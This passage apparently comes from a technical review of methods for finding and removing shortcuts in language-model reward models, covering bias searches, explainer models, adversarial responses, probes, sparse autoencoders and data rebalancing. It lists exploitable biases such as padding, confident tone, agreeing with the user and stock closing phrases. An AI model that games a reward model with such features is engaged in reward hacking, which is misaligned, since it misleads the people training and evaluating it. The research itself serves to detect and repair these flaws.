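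They conclude that the search probably did not miss any obvious and pervasive bias. This seems fair for biases that are common in sampled text and easy to put into words, but the search provides little evidence about rare ones.

### Training a model to explain the scores

The evolutionary search has to be rerun for each topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model that can be reused on new pairs of responses. Given a pair, it generates a description of the features that led the reward model to score one response higher.

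He et al. first fine-tune a small open model on 4,825 pairs of responses for which GPT-4o has written explanations. These explanations are only guesses, so the second stage tests the small model's own guesses against the reward model. For each of 4,000 pairs, the small model proposes several features. A rewriter adds each feature to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. A feature passes if adding it raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. He et al. then train the small model with DPO, using the features that passed as the chosen output and an equal number that failed as the rejected output.

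One of their examples tests the effect of answering directly before giving context, using the question "Why can cattle fly?" Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer to the end of a better response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. However, these edits can change more than the intended feature. The muddled response had suggested that cattle have wings, so the added sentence made it more accurate as well as more direct.

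In the evaluation, the explainer gave three features for each of 300 new pairs. The table shows how often a feature passed both edits, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the explainer. The first column of results comes from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer, first stage only | Explainer, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
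| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

The small model overtook its teacher only after the second stage, so the feedback from the reward model accounts for the advantage. On RM-Mistral-7B, its lead over GPT-4o averaged about 6 percentage points across three training runs. More than half of the explanations still failed at least one of the two edits. The test is also lenient, since a change of any size in the right direction counts as a success. If edits moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of features would pass both.

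He and colleagues also gave each explanation to another language model and asked which response fitted it better. For FsfairX, that model picked the higher-scored response 91.6% of the time, but only 48.4% of explanations passed both edits. Describing how two responses differ is evidently much easier than finding the difference that changed the score.

To find biases, the researchers ran the explainer on 50 pairs and kept a feature only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with a human preference on that pair. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the results. For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six suspected biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, sounding decisive, and quoting precise levels of uncertainty. For example, the polished version of "You can expect around 70% accuracy" replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and "around"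 with "approximately". These descriptions are more specific than a general label such as "style", so they give a rewriter clearer instructions.

He and colleagues used the biases they found in each reward model to make training data for it. GPT-4o added a bias to the rejected response in existing preference pairs, and a second call checked that the chosen response was still better. This gave between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and fine-tuned the reward model on the mixture. As a control, they fine-tuned it on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench both test whether superficial features mislead a scorer:

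| Reward model and benchmark | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| Mistral, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Mistral, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced about 60% to 70% of the improvement for all three reward models, so the method would look better than it is without the control. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they accounted for most of the gains for FsfairX and Mistral. For Skywork, the strongest of the three at the start, they added less than half a point on either benchmark. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and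 fell by 1.3 for Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork, compared with the original models.

### Generating responses that the scorer gets wrong

A search can look directly for responses that the reward model scores wrongly, without first describing a bias. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this with REFORM. They start with a language model trained to write preferred responses. At each step, it proposes its most probable next tokens, and REFORM picks one that gives the unfinished response a low reward, while an extra term keeps the text fluent. The result should be a good response with a low score. To find bad responses with high scores, they use a language model trained on the same preferences with the labels swapped, and pick tokens that raise the reward. Reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for unfinished ones are only approximate.

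A good variant counts as a failure if it scores below the pair's original rejected response, and a bad variant counts as one if it scores above the original chosen response. Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models built from Mistral 7B and trained on two safety datasets. They used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the good variants were still good and the bad ones still bad. REFORM was better at finding failures among good responses than random edits or edits based on a list of attributes, but about as good as they were among bad responses.

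Pathmanathan and Huang then generated variants for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, added the failures to the dataset with correct labels, which enlarged it by about 10%, and retrained from scratch. The new reward models generally lost less accuracy when the test responses contained padding, repetition or misspellings, but not when they contained capitalised words. On unedited pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs, the sampling error is about 2 points, so these drops may be due to chance.

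The low accuracy matters more for the search. A reward model that misjudges a third of ordinary pairs will also misjudge many generated ones, and some of these failures will occur because the model measures quality poorly, not because it uses a shortcut. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the method finds failures but not their causes. Someone still has to find what the failures have in common and test it with counterfactual pairs.

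Access to the reward model's weights would allow a faster search. Gradients estimate how the score would respond to a small change in each token's representation, so the search could use them to find promising edits without trying every one. It would still produce individual texts, and Wang and colleagues note that such adversarial examples do not easily translate into a description of a general bias.

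### Describing what the preferences reward

A developer can also look for shortcuts before training a reward model, by checking the preference data for features that winning responses tend to have. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to turn preference data into a short list of written principles, then evaluates the principles by having AI annotators apply them. Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Wang and colleagues cite *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Movva, Milli and colleagues, as an example of this approach to preference data. A dictionary entry that is more active in winning responses than in losing ones is a candidate shortcut, even if nobody proposed the feature in advance, and the texts where it is most active suggest a name for it.

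These methods find predictive features, but a reward model won't necessarily use them. They also can't detect biases that come from the base model, such as Llama's and Gemma's preferences for different kinds of words.

Fitting the description to the reward model's own choices avoids the second problem. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. Another language model used each rubric to judge pairs of responses, and the rubric received a higher reward the more closely these judgments matched the reward model's preference probabilities. They applied this method to two reward models at OpenAI, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

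The rubric for ordinary users gave high weight to concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and described a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. The expert rubric favoured direct answers and penalised invented details. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model gave a higher score to a page with a better layout, although some of its buttons were broken.

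For the ordinary users, rubrics fitted to the reward model's choices reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted to the users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the human labels. The more accurate rubrics still get about a quarter of the pairs wrong, and an unsuspected shortcut could easily be among the reasons. A rubric can also match the reward model's choices by naming a feature that only correlates with the one driving those choices. The criteria are therefore hypotheses to check with counterfactual tests, which Sodhi and colleagues did not run.

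### When the judge shares the bias

The evolutionary search's final list omits any bias that the judge shares with the reward model. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and broadly aligned with human values, but they used only Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 Turbo favours bold text gives reason to doubt this. A search with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge would have treated the preference for bold text as legitimate and discarded it from the list. The risk of a shared bias is greatest when a language model similar to the judge also labelled the reward model's training data.

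A shortcut can also go unconfirmed when the judge neither favors nor penalizes it. On Python questions, ending with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by 0.88 to 0.96 points, depending on the rewriter. The judge's win rate was 50% with all three rewriters, so the phrase did not count as a confirmed bias. But it adds nothing to an answer about Python, and a language model could learn to use it very easily. Under the counterfactual definition, the phrase is a shortcut even if readers don't mind it.

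The judge can also flag something that people value. One of the 17 candidates is a sentence, in answers about politics, on what would change the writer's view. Another is a suggestion to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress. The researchers considered both undesirable, but many readers would welcome them.

Judges also have unsuspected biases. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for them with a similar loop, in which one language model proposes biases and a test checks whether they mislead the judge. Lai and colleagues used the results to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which even strong judges are wrong more than 50% of the time. That benchmark targets known weaknesses, so the figure doesn't measure a judge's ordinary error rate. The search found biases even in stronger models, but fewer, which supports using the best judge available.

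He and colleagues instead use human preferences to decide which features to suspect. But annotators have their own tastes, and one who disagrees with the reward model about a pair may do so for a reason unrelated to the feature. *One Bias After Another* uses questions with known answers, so its results don't depend on annotators' tastes, but this approach covers only tasks that have a correct answer.

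An easier precaution is to change the order of the filters. A developer can first record every feature with a large effect on the score, then ask judges from several companies to rate those features, and finally have people read the ones the judges rated good or neutral.

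## Looking for the shortcut inside the network

A developer who has a scorer's weights can also look for shortcuts in its activations. A single pass through the network gives evidence about thousands of features and doesn't require a rewriter, but many of those features may never affect the score.

### Fitting a direction

Most methods assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space. Under this assumption, if the feature is answer length, the activations of long answers lie further along the direction than those of short answers, and the task is to find that direction.

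A linear probe finds it by classification. In the usual recipe, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes, the model itself stays frozen. For an activation h, the probe computes

P(feature present) = σ(v·h + c)

where v·h is the dot product, and training adjusts only v and c. The alternative is the difference-of-means direction. Average the activations of texts with the feature, subtract the average of texts without it, and scale the result to length one:

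δ = mean h(with feature) − mean h(without feature), p = δ / |δ|

The difference of means and the best linear probe can point in different directions. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and long answers exceed short ones on average by 1 on the first coordinate and by 0 on the second. Random variation in the two coordinates has equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means then points along the first coordinate. The best linear probe gives the second coordinate a weight of −0.8 for every 1 on the first, because subtracting the second cancels some of the noise in the first. The probe detects length better, but it points 39 degrees away from the direction in which length moves the activation. The difference of means is therefore the better choice for working out how much length adds to a score.

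The last token is usually the one to use. In most reward models, a token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, so only the last token's activation reflects the whole response. These models also compute the score from that activation.

The choice of layer is less obvious. The score depends directly on the last layer, while earlier layers may hold information that the network has not yet turned into a preference. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) measured where the preference forms in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, using about 695 pairs for each. In an earlier Skywork model, the gap between the better and the worse response reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives, it did so between 64% and 78% of the way through, with much more variation between pairs. A direction from the middle of the Skywork model may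 therefore describe something that barely affects its score. A developer can compare directions fitted at several layers, as long as they choose the layer and report the result on different pairs.

The contrast set matters most. If the long answers are mostly about history and the short ones about arithmetic, the difference of means will mix length with topic. Pairing answers with the same content largely cancels the content in the subtraction. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs for RewardHackBench. Lawyers wrote or revised good answers to questions on law and compliance, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to add a single flaw, such as missing caveats, while preserving its length and structure. The flawed versions averaged 1.01 times as many words as the originals, so a direction fitted to these pairs is unlikely to represent length instead of the flaws.

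### Encoded but not necessarily used

A successful probe shows at most that the activations encode a feature. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained linear probes on the last token of frozen reward models for six properties, including verbosity. In the easier version of the task, probes on six 8-billion-parameter models distinguished succinct answers from verbose ones with 78% to 82% accuracy. This result does not establish that any of the six models rewards verbosity.

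The probes' accuracy may not show that they learned much. Probes on three reward models, with 2, 7 and 8 billion parameters, all scored exactly 82.2% on 1,038 test answers. Probes that always predicted the more common label would also get identical scores, so the accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline.

Wang, Huo and colleagues also try to infer which property a reward model relies on for a given response. They group activations by label, compute the centre of each group, and treat closeness between the response's activation and a property's centres as a sign of reliance. But distance weights every direction in the activation equally, including those that don't affect the score. Establishing reliance would require changing the response or its activation and observing the score.

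**Control tasks.** A probe can also learn a task that the network itself has not learned. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly fit any labelling of 4,097 typical points, including random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control is weaker evidence than one that scores 95% and 70%.

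For a reward model, a developer could give each prompt a random label and test the probe on new responses to the same prompts. High accuracy would mean the probe can recognise prompts and might be doing so in the length task too. Putting all responses to a prompt on the same side of the train–test split prevents this.

**Amnesic probing.** Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) proposed amnesic probing to test whether a model uses a feature, which selectivity does not show. The test removes from the activation the directions from which a probe can read the feature, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the output changes. Because any damage to an activation may change the output, removing the same number of random directions serves as a control. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depended on it.

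Either result could be misleading. If the score doesn't change, later layers may have recovered the feature from another trace of it, and if it does change, the subtraction may have removed a correlated feature too. The section on removing shortcuts from a trained model's representation covers whether the subtraction also works as a repair.

### Splitting the score

Most reward models compute the score from the last activation with a linear head, which is a vector of weights w and a constant b:

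r = w·h + b

For any unit direction p, the activation splits into a part along p and a remainder h⊥ at right angles to it, so that h = (p·h)p + h⊥. Substituting this gives

r = (w·p)(p·h) + w·h⊥ + b

The first term is the contribution of p to the score. The factor p·h measures how far the response lies along p, and w·p is the number of points the head adds per unit along p.

Let p be a length direction with w·p = 0.5. If long answers average 7 on p·h and short ones average 3, the gap is 4, and length accounts for 0.5 × 4 = 2 points of reward.

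The arithmetic is exact, but the label "length" may not be. If longer answers also contain more examples, and examples move the activation along p too, some of the 2 points belong to the examples. Pairs with the same content reduce this problem, but they also make the calculation partly redundant. When p is the difference-of-means direction from a set of matched pairs, the average gap along p is |δ|, and so

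(w·p)|δ| = w·δ = average of [r(with feature) − r(without feature)]

The counterfactual test measures this same bias strength from the scores alone, so looking inside the network doesn't improve the estimate for those pairs. It does let a developer compute (w·p)(p·h) for any other response without rewriting it.

Liu and colleagues compute a direction for each flaw using only pairs where the reward model preferred the flawed answer. Every score gap in these pairs is positive, so by the same identity w·p must be positive too. Using that result to show that the head rewards the direction would be circular, and a test would need pairs that played no part in the selection.

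Even a strong alignment with the head can be misleading. Nadaf extracted six concept directions from the Skywork model and measured their cosine with w. The values were 0.34 for agreement, 0.32 for verbosity, 0.29 for both helpfulness and formality, 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging. All six are well above the cosine of about 0.016 that a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have. But confidence and hedging are near opposites, so a head that rewards one should penalise the other. The six directions probably share a component, perhaps general answer quality, that accounts for much of the alignment. In tests on edited text, the same model gave lower scores to more confident versions and to longer ones, although each test used only two or three pairs.

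Nadaf also added each direction to the activations and found that the reward rose linearly. The slopes are almost exactly proportional to the cosines, so this experiment nearly repeats the first measurement and only weakly confirms it.

The score also splits exactly by layer, because the last activation is the sum of what every block of the network has added. Developers can use this split to see which blocks contribute directly to the score, but not to find where a shortcut begins. Nadaf compared each block's contribution with its effect, measured by swapping the block's output between the preferred and the rejected response and recording the change in score. On one helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block of the Skywork model contributed the most, at 5.60 points, but swapping the first feed-forward block had the largest effect, at 30.31 points. Across the 64 blocks, the rank correlation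 between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, though each average covers only three pairs. A mismatch is expected, since changing an early block changes the input to everything after it.

### Using a sparse autoencoder

Probes need a named feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can propose features, because it learns its dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, ... without labels. It approximates an activation as

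h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + constant

Here fᵢ, the strength of entry i, is zero for most entries. If the SAE is trained on the activations that enter the head, we can substitute this sum into the score, and entry i then contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ). Researchers or a language model name each entry based on the texts where it is strongest.

A developer can rank entries by w·dᵢ alone, without any text, but this ignores how often each entry is active. When response A beats response B, each entry contributes (fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B))(w·dᵢ) to the gap between their scores. An entry for "answers the question" might have a w·dᵢ of 0.9 but the same strength in both responses, so it explains none of the gap. An entry for a stock closing phrase, with a w·dᵢ of 0.4 and strengths of 3 in A and 0 in B, explains 1.2 points. The SAE's reconstruction error also affects the score, so the developer should report how much of the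 gap it leaves unexplained.

When the SAE is in an earlier layer, an entry's effect on the score can't be calculated from the head's weights alone, because later layers transform the activation before it reaches the head. Setting the entry to zero, running the remaining layers and recording the change in score measures the effect directly. Doing this for every entry takes a lot of compute, so attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the changes at once, each as roughly fᵢ times the slope of the score with respect to fᵢ. The best candidates are then tested directly by setting each one to zero.

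### Two SAE methods for reward models

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used an SAE to find safety features in existing reward models. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained an SAE with 16,384 entries on activations from three-quarters of the way through each network. For each entry they added up its strength at the end of every sentence, over all chosen and all rejected responses, and computed

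s = (chosen − rejected) / (chosen + rejected + C)

where C is an average that keeps rare entries from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the entries with the largest s, positive or negative, for relevance to safety, and 32 entries with the top rating remained.

To test whether these entries track safety, Shi and colleagues used them to choose which training pairs to corrupt. They flipped the labels of the 5% of pairs in which the chosen response looked safest by these entries, and retrained. For comparison, they flipped random pairs, or pairs selected by the reward gap. The 1-billion-parameter model gave these RewardBench scores:

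| Labels flipped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| random 5% | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% selected by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% selected by SAFER | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Safety performance fell by about 20 points while chat performance did not drop, so the entries identify pairs that matter specifically for safety. Using the entries to clean the data had a much smaller effect. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety performance from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one.

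The ranking by s does not use the reward. It finds entries that differ between chosen and rejected responses and so help predict which response was chosen. The retraining shows that the selected pairs matter, but not that the original model used those entries.

SAFER uses GPT-4o's rating partly to remove entries that separate chosen from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety. For someone looking for shortcuts, these discarded entries are the most interesting part, because they are the candidate shortcuts. A developer could keep the list, rank it by effect on the score and test the top entries with counterfactual pairs.

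SARM instead builds the SAE into a new reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, first trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it processed about a billion tokens of web text. They then discarded all later layers, froze the SAE's encoder, and trained the earlier layers and a linear head on 80,000 comparisons. The score is a weighted sum of the active entries, so each entry's contribution can be calculated exactly.

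The largest version of SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model with 7.5 billion. Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned dictionary helps. The two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2. Developers can use SARM to build a new reward model with readable features, but they can't use it to explain an existing one.

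How we interpret the published entries also depends heavily on their names. GPT-4o labeled one entry with a positive weight "ethical considerations", but its example texts include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." It labeled another "calculations and programming", though two of its three examples end with a boxed final answer. The head might be rewarding polite closings and boxed answers. The examples are not enough to tell, but a counterfactual test could check this.

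### Would reading the samples have been enough?

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a forum post, Logan Riggs examined a reward model of about 7 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. He analyzed the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, using a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of about 32,000 entries at each of six layers. He narrowed each dictionary to 300 entries with attribution patching, then removed those entries one at a time.

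The reward model had learned several shortcuts. Removing an entry for "I don't know" raised one response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting error. The model penalized web addresses so heavily that it scored a made-up address below an irrelevant fact about Paris.

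The explanations were incomplete. Removing the relevant entries usually closed only part of the reward gap, and some of the gap also remained after removing the five strongest entries for parts of web addresses. Entries for film titles and famous names seemed to matter, but Riggs could not use them to find edits that changed the reward as expected.

A commenter objected that the post never compared its method with the simpler one of reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they have in common, and editing some text to check. The commenter said that people at AI companies already do this and that it finds strong shortcuts such as length. Riggs replied that SAE entries help to isolate an effect. For example, someone who shortens a response may also delete its final full stop, and the entries can show that a second rewarded feature has changed.

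Another commenter then counted strings in the training data. "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the chosen one in 199, so picking the response without it is right in 83% of these pairs. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, or 58%. Once someone knew which string to count, a few lines of code were enough to find the likely source of the strongest shortcut.

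Nobody compared the two methods directly, so the objection remains unanswered. The evolutionary search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy has since automated the simpler method, and it found biases as odd as triple spaces without examining the network's internals. An SAE would now have to outperform that search as well as a person reading samples.

### Features for finished answers

A feature's ability to separate good responses from bad ones is weak evidence about what it represents. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these solutions. They measured the separation between the two groups with the silhouette score,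 which is near 1 when the groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap.

Across all 16,384 entries, the silhouette was 0.005. After they kept only the entries that separated the groups individually and projected them onto a map, it rose to 0.79. Entries chosen for separating two groups will naturally separate them, so this jump is partly a product of the selection. The controls explain much of the rest. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random good solution above a random bad one, so 0.5 is guessing:

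| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only words and phrases | AUC 0.83 in cross-validation, 0.75 on held-out text |
| Length, finished reasoning block and boxed answer | AUC 0.70 |
| Length alone | AUC 0.60 |
| SAE trained on ordinary text, without rewards | Silhouette 0.01, no entry passed the selection |

The text classifier revealed the confound. It separated the groups well without access to the network's activations, and its strongest cues for good solutions included "boxed" and "final answer". A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. The SAE trained on ordinary text, without this dataset, found no such separation, which showed that the clean clusters came from fitting the dataset.

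Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. Completeness clearly matters, but it may not be the main difference. The AUC of 0.70 for the three structural cues has an uncertainty of 0.20, and the text classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers deleted the answer-formatting words. All results come from single runs. Comparing only complete solutions, some right and some wrong, would test more directly whether any of the features track reasoning.

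The text classifier takes almost no compute, and it applies equally to SAFER and any other method that ranks features by how well they separate chosen from rejected responses.

### When inspection adds something

When a feature is easy to name and edit, testing with counterfactual pairs takes less work than looking inside the network, and it directly measures the feature's effect on the model's output. It also works on models whose weights are not available.

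Inspection is more useful for checking the edits. When a rewriter lengthens a response, the developer can compare SAE entries before and after to see which other rewarded features changed, then discard or repair the pair. This helps most with features such as length, which no rewriter can change without changing something else.

An SAE can also screen many candidate features, because it gives the strength of thousands of entries for each response in one pass, while a text-based search needs new rewrites for every feature. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses this to look for entries that predict preferences but are brittle under rephrasing that preserves the text's meaning. Such brittleness is a reasonable symptom of a shortcut.

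Finally, inspection can reveal effects that don't show up in the total score. If an edit adds 2 points through length and loses 2 through formatting, the score doesn't change, but inspection shows both contributions. A direction can also have a large w·p even though the test responses barely vary along it. The text tests would then show no effect, but a language model trained against the scorer could learn to write responses that move along that direction.

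Each of these results is only a hypothesis until editing the text changes the score. Riggs's entries for famous names looked important inside the network, but editing the text did not change the score.

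## Removing a shortcut by changing the training data

Once a counterfactual test has confirmed a shortcut, the most direct fix is to change the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and then retrain the model.

### Rebalancing and reweighting

The longer response was better in 80 of the 100 pairs. A developer can drop 60 of those 80 at random, which leaves 20 pairs where the longer response is better and 20 where the shorter one is. The best weight for length is then ln(20/20) = 0. The rough quality measure, which is right in 75% of pairs, keeps its weight of 1.10 and alone determines the model's choice in every pair. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 75%.

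However, accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new pairs from the original source, where the longer response is still better 80% of the time. A developer who looked only at ordinary held-out accuracy would conclude that the repair made the scorer worse. Dropping pairs also throws away 60 human judgments.

Reweighting keeps all 100 pairs. If each conflicting pair counts four times in the loss, the two sides have equal weight (80 each) and the model again gives length a weight of zero. Unequal weights make the fit noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the weighted set is equivalent to (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 160² / (80 × 1 + 20 × 16) = 64 equally weighted pairs, compared with 40 after dropping. But 20 pairs now carry half the total weight, so one mislabelled conflicting pair distorts the fit as much as four mislabelled ordinary ones. A large network may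 also memorise the 20. Once it ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair's gradient is so close to zero that multiplying it by four has almost no effect.

Neither method works when there are no conflicting pairs. If the longer response won all 100 comparisons, balancing would drop every pair, and there would be no conflicting pairs to multiply by four. Several shortcuts at once cause the same problem, because five features that can each agree or conflict with the label make 32 groups, and the rarest may well be empty.

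Balancing can even create the opposite bias. Suppose the quality measure partly responds to worked examples, which long answers tend to contain. In the 40 balanced pairs, it might then do better when the winner is the longer response:

| | Winner is longer | Winner is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Quality measure picks the winner | 18 | 12 |
| Quality measure picks the loser | 2 | 8 |

The quality measure is still right in 30 of 40 pairs, and length alone still predicts nothing. But the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are 1.30 for quality and −0.49 for length, because subtracting points for length corrects the quality measure's bias towards long answers. Padding an answer would now lower its score. Something like this may have happened to the newer reward models that penalise verbose correct answers.

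### Refitting only the last layer

Removing a shortcut may not require retraining the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started from image classifiers that had already learned a shortcut. In the Waterbirds benchmark, most training photos show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. A network trained in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of about 75%. Refitting only its final layer on a small set of photos with balanced backgrounds raised this to about 93%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from about 47% to 88%. The networks had evidently already encoded the intended feature, but their final layers had weighted it badly.

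The idea also applies to a reward model's linear head. Refitting its weights w means running a logistic regression on the differences h(chosen) − h(rejected), which takes very little compute once the activations are stored.

But the refit, like rebalancing, needs conflicting pairs. It can only reweight what the last activation already contains, so if earlier layers have merged length and thoroughness into a single direction, no choice of w will separate them. With 4,096 weights and only a few hundred balanced pairs, many heads fit the data perfectly, and some still use length. Penalising large weights narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a head that ignores length. Each of the two image benchmarks also had one known shortcut, labelled in every image of the balanced set, whereas a reward model may have dozens that nobody has labelled.

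### Borrowing responses from other prompts

When conflicting pairs are scarce, a developer has to make some. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, do this without writing any new text. They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two responses plus four written for other prompts. Six responses form 15 pairs:

- One is the original comparison, with its original label.
- Eight match one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one. The prompt's own response wins, even if it lost the original comparison.
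- Six match two borrowed responses. The label is a tie.

A prompt's own responses and the borrowed ones are about equally long on average, so the winner should be the longer response in about four of the eight mixed pairs. If the longer response won 80% of the original comparisons, it wins only (0.8 + 4) / 9 = 53% of the enlarged set, ignoring the ties. The method is attractive mainly because the same arithmetic applies to bold text, emojis and features that nobody has thought of.

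Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, because an off-topic answer is obvious. Liu, Xiong and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding the pairs they kept increased the training set from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

Their baseline was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner. Training on the augmented data raised its average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on hard chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The augmented model also favored shorter responses. When they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, the selected responses averaged 1,770 characters, down from 2,992 with the baseline. In a length-adjusted comparison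 with GPT-4's responses, the augmented model's selections won 62.8% of the time, and the baseline's won 40.5%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), a separate project, also found the augmentation effective.

The ties contributed little. A language model trained with DPO on the reward model's choices won 52.5% of the length-adjusted comparisons when the ties were included and 51.7% when they were not.

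A flexible network could still fit every new label by checking the topic first and then preferring the longer of two on-topic responses. No borrowed pair contradicts this rule, because none contains two on-topic responses. The drop in length suggests that the network didn't fully learn the rule, but only the original comparisons discouraged it.

### Editing the responses

A language model can write on-topic pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that edits the features that should count. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that determine quality for a question, such as factuality or relevance, then improves a weaker answer or worsens a better one on a single attribute. Crome pairs each edited answer with its original and labels the better version as preferred.

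Such edits have side effects, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Two essays on Napoleon are equally useless to someone changing a tyre, so any gap between their scores must come from something else, such as length or style. For a gap g, the loss on a tie is

tie loss = −½ [log σ(g) + log σ(−g)]

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when either answer leads by 2 points. As with RRM, nobody has to name the shortcut.

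Srivastava and colleagues trained Crome, RRM and an ordinary reward model on UltraFeedback. These are the RewardBench accuracies for Bradley–Terry models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma:

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

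Crome's lead over RRM is mostly in safety, where it ranged from 6.5 to 12.4 points across three base models and two kinds of reward model. On hard chat questions, each method won half of the comparisons.

Part of Crome's lead over RRM may come from Gemini's knowledge rather than the design of the pairs, because RRM doesn't use a stronger model. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker editor, Gemma 3 27B, and take Crome's continued lead as evidence that the method itself is responsible. But for the pairwise version of the reward model, the lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points with Gemini to 2.6 with Gemma, so the editor seems to matter a good deal.

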